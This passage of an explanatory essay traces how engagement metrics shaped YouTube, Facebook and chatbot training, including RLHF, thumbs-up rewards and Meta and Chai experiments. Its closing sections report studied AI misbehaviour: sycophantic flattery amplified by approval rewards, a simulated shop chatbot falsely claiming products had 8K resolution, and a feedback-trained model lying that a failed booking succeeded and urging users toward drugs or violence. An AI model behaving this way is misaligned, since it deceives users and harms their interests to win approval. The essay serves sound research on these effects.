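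A YouTube employee conducted the interview, and the company released no data to support the claims made in it. Other decisions suggest that watch time still matters a great deal. A tool that YouTube extended in December 2025 lets creators test different titles for a video and picks the winner by watch time per showing, the same quantity that favored video B. From February 2027, new creators will need 8,000 hours of qualifying watch time, or 20 million qualifying views of Shorts, to join YouTube's main revenue-sharing program.

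YouTube may therefore have adopted a broader company-wide goal while still using viewing to decide whether to launch particular changes. The best evidence that satisfaction now comes first would be a change that YouTube kept even though people watched less. But Beaupré said that YouTube would not have launched a recent redesign, which enlarged the thumbnails on its desktop homepage, if viewing had fallen.

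## Social media, 2004–2026: advertising and the engagement metric

Facebook opened in 2004 as a website for Harvard students and began selling small advertisements within its first year. Nearly all its revenue still comes from advertising. Facebook was trying to increase its number of users before it made any profit, so the order of events does not quite fit the claim that early revenue fixes what a company optimizes for, although Facebook should be one of the clearest examples if the claim is true.

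### Users before profits

Facebook's first ads were banners and "flyers," cheap notices aimed at the students of one campus. In September 2006 the company let anyone over 13 join and introduced the News Feed, which collected friends' posts on one page. In October 2007 Microsoft paid $240 million for 1.6% of Facebook, in a deal that included an advertising partnership. That price valued Facebook at $15 billion ($240 million / 0.016), or about 98 times its 2007 revenue of $153 million. Facebook lost money in 2007 and 2008 and made its first annual profit in 2009, according to its *Amendment No. 4 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), filed for its initial public offering.

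By 2008 Facebook had a team whose job was to increase the number of monthly active users. Facebook therefore had advertising revenue before it adopted this growth metric, but didn't profit from advertising until afterward. The price Microsoft paid makes sense only as a bet on future revenue, so expected advertising revenue may have encouraged Facebook to pursue users. But it can't have been the only reason, because a social network is more useful when more of a person's friends are on it, and Facebook would also have needed a large audience to support itself through subscriptions or payments.

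Facebook also kept adding users on phones, where it showed no ads and earned nothing from them. At the end of 2011, more than 425 million people a month used it on their phones. MarTech's *Facebook Files To Go Public, The S-1 Is Live* quotes the company's warning to investors that people switching from computers to phones could reduce its revenue. A company that cared only about current advertising revenue would have been slower to encourage the switch.

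### How users became revenue

Once Facebook had a large audience, advertising revenue grew quickly. The figures below come from MarTech's *Facebook’s $5 Billion IPO, By The Numbers*.

| Year | Revenue | Share from advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $777 million | 98% |
| 2010 | $1.97 billion | 95% |
| 2011 | $3.71 billion | 85% |

Advertising's share of Facebook's revenue fell because Facebook took a cut of what players spent on virtual goods in games on the site. The games company Zynga accounted for 12% of Facebook's total revenue in 2011.

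Facebook showed 42% more ads in 2011 than in 2010, mostly because it had more users, and charged 18% more per ad, according to Digiday's *5 Most Interesting Advertising Parts of Facebook's IPO Filing*. Together, these increases account for essentially all of the rise in its advertising revenue from about $1.87 billion to $3.15 billion (1.42 × 1.18 = 1.68). Facebook averaged 483 million daily users in December 2011, 48% more than a year earlier, according to infoDOCKET's *A selection of fast facts and stats found in the Facebook IPO* (2012). At this stage, the number of users was a good proxy for advertising revenue.

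Two changes in 2012 made each user's time more valuable to Facebook (now Meta). The company began putting ads in the feed itself, including on phones, so people saw more ads the longer they scrolled. It also improved its targeting. Its results for the third quarter of 2012 listed new products including Custom Audiences, which let advertisers reach people already on their customer lists. By the end of 2013, phones brought in more than half of Facebook's advertising revenue.

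### From time spent to "meaningful social interactions"

Time spent became an explicit goal soon afterwards. Reuters reported that at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, set goals of raising time spent by double-digit percentages.

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions." He expected time spent on Facebook to fall. A few weeks later, the company told investors that it had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. That was about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

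In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents it had obtained about the new metric. A like was worth one point, a reshare without added text five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text 30. Facebook also adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected. The table leaves out that adjustment and scores two invented posts: a holiday photo and an accusation against a politician.

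| Response | Points each | Holiday photo | Political accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 (200 points) | 30 (30 points) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 10 (50 points) | 20 (100 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 (60 points) | 25 (750 points) |
| Total score | | 310 | 880 |

The accusation scores almost three times as many points as the photo, with just over a third as many responses. The score is the same whether the 25 comments are friendly or furious. According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people.

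Facebook's response to these warnings is some of the best evidence of how strongly the metric influenced its decisions. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for some posts about politics and health. But an employee wrote in 2020, after a meeting with Zuckerberg, that the company would not extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. The metric was only about two years old then, so early advertising revenue had not fixed this particular metric in place.

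The 2018 change was also less of a break with engagement than Facebook made it sound. Comments and reshares are forms of engagement too, and the Journal reported that their decline in 2017 had worried the company. Time spent later became prominent again. In April 2023 Zuckerberg told investors that AI recommendations had increased time spent on Instagram, which Meta also owns, by more than 24% since it launched Reels, its short-video feature.

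### Why free services may favor advertisers

Economists have studied when advertising leads a company to design a worse service. *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets* (Choi and Jeon, 2022) considers designs that help advertisers at users' expense, or the reverse. For example, collecting more personal data makes ads more valuable but reduces users' privacy.

In an invented example of the model, joining a platform is more trouble for some people than for others, so each extra dollar of value it offers attracts another million users. The platform has no costs and keeps half of what each user is worth to advertisers.

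| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value offered to each user | $10 | $8 |
| Value of each user to advertisers | $6 | $8 |
| Number of users if the service is free | 10 million | 8 million |
| Platform's profit if the service is free | $30 million | $32 million |
| Users' total benefit if the service is free | $50 million | $32 million |
| Platform's profit if it charges the best price | $42 million | $36 million |

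A platform committed to a free service chooses Design 2. It gains $2 million, advertisers gain another $2 million, and users lose $18 million. The platform takes into account the two million people who leave, because it loses their advertising revenue, but not the loss to those who stay.

If the platform can charge users, it chooses Design 1 and charges $3.50, since the price lets it recover part of the extra value. Choi and Jeon show more generally that a monopoly that can set any price for users never favours advertisers too much, while one that has to charge nothing always does. Users don't necessarily gain from paying, however. In this example, their total benefit would be about $21 million with Design 1 at $3.50, less than the $32 million they get from the worse service for free.

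The bias also depends on competition. With strong enough competition, even a free platform in the model favors users, because it could otherwise lose them. Choi and Jeon think this matches Facebook's history. They cite Dina Srinivasan's finding that Facebook promised more privacy when it was competing with MySpace, an older social network, and weakened its protections as its rivals disappeared. If this is right, Facebook's design changed considerably while its main source of revenue stayed the same, so early revenue can't explain the change by itself.

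### Addictive design

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model the sale of attention more directly. They call a service addictive if a design choice makes it less worth joining but makes each extra minute more tempting to someone who has joined. Users in the model can foresee this and refuse to join.

In one of their examples, a user who spends time *a* on a service with addictiveness *d* receives a net benefit of

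1 − e^−(a − d) − 0.5a,

where the last term is the cost of the user's time. The user keeps going until another minute is worth no more than it costs, which happens at a = d + 0.69. The net benefit is then about 0.15 − 0.5d. If the service isn't addictive at all, the user spends 0.69 units of time and gains 0.15.

A single ad-funded platform earns more the longer the user stays. If nothing else limits the user's time, the platform raises *d* to about 0.31, the highest level at which the user will still join. Time spent rises 44%, to 1.0, which would look like a success in the platform's usage data, but the user's net benefit falls to zero.

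A platform that charges a fixed fee regardless of time spent sets addictiveness to zero, because addictiveness only lowers the fee people will pay. But a monopoly would charge the full 0.15, again leaving the user with no net benefit. Ichihashi and Kim also find that users are better off with free, addictive services than with paid ones when several platforms compete for a fixed amount of attention.

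The two models differ on whether competition helps users. In Choi and Jeon's model, enough competition makes a free platform treat users better. In Ichihashi and Kim's, competition can make platforms more addictive when people have little spare time, because each platform tries to take users' time from the others. The difference matters for Facebook, which by the late 2010s was competing with YouTube and TikTok for people's time.

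In both models, design depends on current revenue, so a company has no reason to keep an addictive design after it switches to a fixed fee. In practice, the switch might change less than Ichihashi and Kim predict. In their model, the fee doesn't depend on use at all, but Netflix found that members who watched more were less likely to cancel.

### Search ads and the unit of sale

Advertising does not always reward a company for keeping people on its site. Google sells most of its search ads by the click, and a click sends the user to another website. If 3% of searches lead to a click worth $1, then 1,000 searches bring in $30, whether people spend ten seconds or ten minutes on the page.

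Ads in a feed work differently, because revenue rises with the number of posts a person scrolls through. Suppose a feed contains one ad for every six posts and advertisers pay $5 per 1,000 ads shown. Someone who scrolls through 120 posts sees 20 ads and brings in 10 cents, while someone who scrolls through 240 posts brings in 20 cents.

Charging advertisers by the click would not remove this incentive from a feed. Relatively few people clicked on Facebook's ads in 2012, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Poynter (2012). Those who do click can return to the feed afterwards, and the longer they scroll, the more chances they have to click another ad. The incentive depends on whether extra time creates more opportunities to sell something, and this applies equally to the ads in ChatGPT.

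Search advertising has its own bias. Google's founders wrote in 1998, before Google sold ads, that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers." *Advertising is an emergent property* quotes this warning next to Google's advertising revenue for the last quarter of 2024, $72.5 billion. A search engine can earn more by giving ads more of the page, even if the results become less relevant. Poor results might also lead people to search again and see more ads, but the main danger for users is getting worse answers rather than losing time.

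### When more use stops being better

More engagement can be good for users up to a point, which makes it hard for a platform to know when to stop increasing it. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user whose impulsive self can keep scrolling after the reflective self has had enough. In one case they consider, the same content appeals to both selves.

In the earlier example from this model, the considered self wanted five items on average, each of which was worth two units and took time worth one unit. Suppose that content with more impulsive appeal is also more enjoyable. If *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, each of the five wanted items is worth 2 + *p*. The user's net gain is 5(1 + *p*) − *p*/(1 − *p*), where the last term is the time lost to unwanted items.

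| Chance of being hooked (p) | Average items per session | Net gain to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.80 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | 14.0 | 0.5 |

In the table, the user is better off after the first increase in session length but worse off after each later one. A platform that measures only the middle column has no reason to stop lengthening sessions. Just above 0.9, the net gain turns negative and the user quits, so engagement is highest where the service is barely worth using.

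Even a platform run only to make its users happy has this problem, so replacing advertising with subscriptions would not be enough. The platform would also need other evidence of what people value, such as surveys.

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a newest-first feed. In February 2023 they recorded the first ten tweets in each feed for 806 American users, showed the users these tweets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see more like them.

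People rated the tweets that the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary.) But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the newest-first feed. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so at least for political content, a feed that increased time spent did not match what people said they preferred.

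Ranking by stated preferences had a drawback too. When the researchers picked the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

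### Experiments on use and wellbeing

Ratings of single tweets don't measure wellbeing. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues studied wellbeing in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by paying people to leave Facebook. They asked 2,743 users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Among those who asked for less than $102, they randomly chose some to deactivate and compared them with the rest.

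Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family or watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Their self-reported wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. After the experiment, people who had left used Facebook less than the comparison group, which suggests some of their earlier use had been habit.

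A second experiment looked at habit and self-control directly. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. Some received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less.

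The researchers also gave some participants an optional tool for setting daily limits that they usually couldn't override immediately. 78% of them set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Few people would have set such limits if they were already using their phones only as much as they wanted.

The researchers estimate from these results that people would use the apps 31% less, a drop of 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. This figure depends on a model of how habits form, comes from volunteers during the pandemic, and covers web browsing as well as social media. But if it is even roughly right, a feed that showed ads at a constant rate would earn nearly a third of its revenue from time that users wished they had spent on something else.

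Most people seem to overuse social media but still value it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that poor self-control costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their American users. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

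The effects on wellbeing were also small here. Paying people to cut their use raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration. The changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. A later study of people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks found an improvement of about 0.05 standard deviations. These experiments provide little evidence about children. People who quit alone also still have friends online, so quitting together might have a different effect.

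Facebook found that its own short experiments could mislead it about engagement. Its data scientists reported in 2022 that sending people only a few of the most relevant notifications reduced use at first but increased both use and satisfaction in the long run. A team that judged the change after a week or two would have rejected it. Pursuing long-term engagement can therefore be better for users than pursuing short-term engagement, though in this case Facebook did not have to choose between its users' satisfaction and its own traffic.

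### The trials of 2026

Thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of deliberately designing addictive products. A young woman identified as K.G.M. brought the first to reach a verdict in Los Angeles. She said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants.

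The trial produced unusually direct evidence about Meta's internal targets. Zuckerberg had told Congress in 2024 that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximizing time spent. Shown the emails from 2014 and 2015, he testified that the company once had such goals but had since changed its approach. Jurors also saw a more recent Instagram document that listed average daily use of 40 minutes for 2023 and 46 minutes for 2026, a 15% increase. Whether Meta treated those numbers as goals or as forecasts, it was still tracking time spent and planning for it to rise.

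Meta argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties had other causes, including her home life, and that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. Google said YouTube is a streaming service, not a social network. In March 2026 the jury found both companies liable, one day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Meta appealed in July. It disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

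In August Meta agreed to pay a much larger sum, $17 billion, and to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended another trial and settled claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October Meta settled with a teenager during a further trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

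Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accuses the company of putting growth metrics ahead of safety but objects to the verdicts. The verdicts matter less than the documents for the claim about early profits, because a jury can decide that a design harmed someone without deciding why the company chose it, and a settlement doesn't even establish the harm.

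### Lock-in or continuing revenue

The first three links in the claim hold for Facebook, at least from 2012. Advertising money went to the company that controlled the design, its teams used engagement as a proxy, and they tuned the feed to raise it. The fourth link, lock-in, is much weaker.

Facebook changed its metrics repeatedly, from active users to time spent, then to comments and reshares, and later back towards time. In 2018 it accepted a visible fall in use to make one of these changes, so it was evidently able to switch when it wanted to. The broader aim of getting people to use the service more lasted, and advertising rewarded that aim throughout. Advertising made up about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024, the same share as in 2009.

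The dip to 85% in 2011 is a weak test because it was brief and the other revenue came mostly from games, which also earned more when people played longer.

Newer companies provide a better test of whether early profits fixed the metric. TikTok emerged more than a decade after Facebook and also depends mainly on advertising. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. TikTok had no old metric to protect, so it probably chose engagement because engagement still brought in advertising revenue.

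Meta could still be locked in to engagement, because nothing has yet put this to the test. Its staff, data and advertising systems have developed around engagement for well over a decade, and replacing them would be expensive. Since November 2023, the company has sold ad-free subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram in Europe, and subscribers pay the same amount however long they scroll. If subscriptions became a large share of revenue and Meta still ranked subscribers' feeds to maximize time spent, even when this made them more likely to cancel, that would be good evidence of lock-in. While subscribers remain a small minority, Meta may rank their feeds the same way as everyone else's just because it is cheaper.

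## Training chatbots on approval and engagement, 2022–2025

A chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a social media feed only selects from existing posts. A company that trains a chatbot to raise a metric can therefore change its tone, its advice and how readily it agrees. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. OpenAI popularized RLHF in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

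### How RLHF works

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then train it on example prompts with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. RLHF usually comes after that.

The developer begins by collecting comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer then uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score *r*. The standard formula, known as Bradley–Terry, assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

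P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated.

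In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, so the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to increase is

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect optimization, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β).

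This can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model initially gives a flattering answer 20% of the time and a candid one otherwise, and raters prefer the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons. The flattering answer then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the model ends up flattering 27% of the time. If β is 0.1, it flatters 94% of the time.

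*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this idealized case, with unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. Real training has neither, so the example indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. The best-known evidence that human raters encourage it is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 label the pairs of answers in 15,000 comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

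Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower than the persuasive answer 45% of the time. Optimizing for these scores had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while two kinds decreased when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model.

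More recent work suggests that raters are less to blame for chatbots' agreeableness. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right and agreeing was therefore appropriate.

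The averages don't show a large difference on mistaken moral claims. Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. The difference matters commercially because free feedback, like Chatbot Arena's votes, comes from users judging answers to their own questions.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers had released every intermediate version. On all three tests, the models' scores before preference training were at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model, a later stage of training on checkable tasks raised agreement with users' opinions from 82% to 94%, so sycophancy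 can increase without anyone rewarding approval.

These results are evidence against the simple claim that RLHF makes honest models sycophantic, but they are weaker evidence about large commercial chatbots. The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already been through preference training. Their developers also did not reward thumbs-up clicks or longer conversations, and such rewards may well encourage more flattery than paid raters do.

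### What an immediate rating misses

A rater usually judges an answer within minutes, before anyone has acted on it. The rating therefore can't reflect whether the advice leads to a bad purchase, or whether the conversation is one of hundreds that gradually replace time with friends.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can go badly wrong in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products, while another language model, playing the shopper, had to ask about them and rated the service. The researchers scored the actual outcome as −1 if the shopper bought something that lacked a required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

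When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the average outcome fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, though neither did. When the shopper learned the result of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and outcomes improved together. The chatbot trained on these later ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

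In the simulated shop, the delay was easy to remove because the shopper could find out at once whether the television was suitable. Effects on loneliness or habits are much harder to simulate, and a developer who waits for them to appear can't easily tell which answers contributed to them. Someone who sends a chatbot 30 messages a day receives 840 answers in four weeks. If they then report feeling worse, the developer has only one score for all those answers.

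Commercial incentives add to this difficulty. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimized for wellbeing, argues that usage-based pricing and retention goals reward companies for keeping users satisfied in the moment, and that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes. Even a company that pursues long-term use may train on single answers. When Meta trained the AI characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, its reinforcement learning held the earlier conversation fixed and improved only the next reply.

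### Rewarding the thumbs-up

A company can use product metrics to develop a chatbot in several ways. It can reward answers that get a thumbs-up or keep the user talking. It can also choose between finished models by how much people use them, or adjust the chatbot's personality without retraining it.

Thumbs-up ratings are the most direct way for user approval to enter training. OpenAI used them in the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. A company would normally combine them with other scores, and their weight can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.6 on quality and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.7. If thumbs-up has weight *w* and quality has the rest, the totals are 0.6 − 0.3*w* for the candid answer and 0.5 + 0.2*w* for the flattering one, so the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above 0.2.

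| Weight on thumbs-up | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The flattering answer scores higher once thumbs-up has more than 20% of the weight. In general, the threshold is the gap in quality divided by the sum of the gaps in quality and thumbs-up, here 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4). The threshold is therefore lowest when flattery reduces *measured* quality only slightly. If the quality score misses half the harm, the true gap is 0.2 and the threshold should be a third, but it remains a fifth.

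Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried this kind of mixture on Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI. They used the "love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can add to an answer, partly because it was linked to retention. Users whose share of love reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot are likely both to react and to return.

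The researchers trained a reward model to predict love reactions, then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The weight on love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which is 0%, 9% or 23% of the total. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 20% in the example, because Meta applied each reward to a separate set of prompts.

| Weight on love | Change in love reactions from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
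|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The love reactions come from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, so they are good evidence that rewarding approval changes how a real product behaves. About one answer in a thousand received a heart initially, so a 28% rise means only about 280 more per million answers. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

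Hearts were a flawed proxy because people often leave one as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to a user who had just arrived. The two versions trained on love reactions also asked only about half as many follow-up questions, so rewarding approval made the chatbot more cheerful but, in this respect, less engaging.

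Missing feedback is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, although most users never press the button. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for data such as clicks, copies and skips, because a missing click doesn't prove dislike and some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction. The correction makes such data more usable for training, but even a perfect estimate would measure only how likely users are to click.

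### Rewarding the next message

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional friends, mentors and other characters, made continued conversation an explicit target. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on the app's conversations. The simplest version of the method counted an answer as engaging if the user replied to it. It therefore counted the last answer in every conversation as not engaging, whether the user stopped out of boredom or to go to sleep.

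For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible answers, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This did not retrain the chatbot. The researchers tested three versions of the reward model on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
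|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether users would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so a team that judged its chatbots by conversation length would have chosen the worst version for retention. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two is hard to dismiss as chance.

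Chai's results also show that conversation length is a crude measure. Delaying each answer by an extra second shortened conversations by 3%, even though what the chatbot wrote did not change. None of these figures measures whether the conversations were good for users.

Meta later used a similar signal for its AI characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of them released between July 2024 and April 2025. One model predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and another predicted a thumbs-up. Meta found user signals too noisy to serve as the main reward, so it used these predictions to select good answers for fine-tuning.

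The main reward came from trained annotators, whom Meta asked to rank answers by how engaging they were. A company can therefore use ordinary RLHF to optimize a chatbot for engagement without any data on how long people use it. Outsiders learn little about a company's target from its use of human raters unless it also publishes the question it asks them.

### Choosing between finished models

A company can also select for engagement without training on it. It trains several versions of a chatbot, compares them in an A/B test and releases the one people use most. Whatever makes that version more engaging then reaches all users, even if nobody intended it.

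Suppose a team trains four versions of a chatbot in each round and keeps the most engaging one, without ever rewarding flattery itself. The versions differ slightly, by chance, in how flattering they are. The most engaging of the four will average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on engagement. If the correlation between engagement and flattery is only 0.3, that version will also be about 0.31 standard deviations more flattering than average. If each round starts from the version kept in the previous round and varies just as much, after eight rounds the chatbot will be about 2.5 standard deviations more flattering than the original.

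These numbers are invented, and a team that also tested for flattery could stop the drift. But repeated selection is common practice. For each update to its characters, Meta typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one for a week. It measured breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them, if they used them at all). Seven of the eight released versions improved on the previous one. The largest improvements were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

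Version 12 was the exception, and Nie and colleagues are unusually open about it. The reward model trained on user traffic gave it a 70.7% win rate over version 11, but among actual users breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had also started using far too many emojis. Meta concluded that it had optimized too hard for an imperfect reward model, and then tried to keep this win rate below 65%.

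Meta was able to correct the mistake because the live test measured how much users wrote, and they wrote less. The test would not have caught a version that increased use while making people lonelier. Meta ran separate safety checks before each release, but these looked for violations of its rules, and a chatbot can be a bad companion without breaking those rules.

Companies can select models for user approval before releasing them. Han and colleagues compared ten earlier versions of Meta AI, none trained directly for love reactions. The average love score their reward model predicted for each version on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a 0.95 correlation with how users later reacted. They suggested using this score to block releases that would reduce love reactions, alongside checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

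### Personality settings

Some chatbots let users choose a personality, such as warm or blunt, or write their own instructions. The system adds these settings to every conversation without changing the underlying model. Commercial metrics influence the chatbot's behavior when the company chooses the default personality, or which ones to offer, based on how much people use them.

The more closely a chatbot follows such instructions, the more effect the setting has. On Meta's platform, users write descriptions of the characters they want. In Meta's tests, the share of answers that violated those descriptions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. This is an improvement for a user who wants a sarcastic pirate, and probably also for one who wants a partner who never disagrees, though it may serve that user less well.

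Information about the user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite unjustified agreement, with and without a profile of the user just before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation, even another person's, also raised it, while a long neutral text slightly reduced it. This is only indirect evidence about personality settings, because a profile describes the user rather than the chatbot.

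Companies can also train a personality into a model by having another AI grade its answers. The same researchers trained a small Llama model this way, with grading instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher than with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect; among values picked at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Still, a company could write "be supportive" into its grading instructions for good reasons and get a more sycophantic chatbot.

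### Experiments with simulated users

The experiments at Chai and Meta used real products and real people, which limited how much harm the researchers could allow. Simulations can test more harmful behavior, but their results depend on how well a language model imitates human reactions.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking system returned an error. Because users gave poor ratings when it reported the error, it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them to give in.

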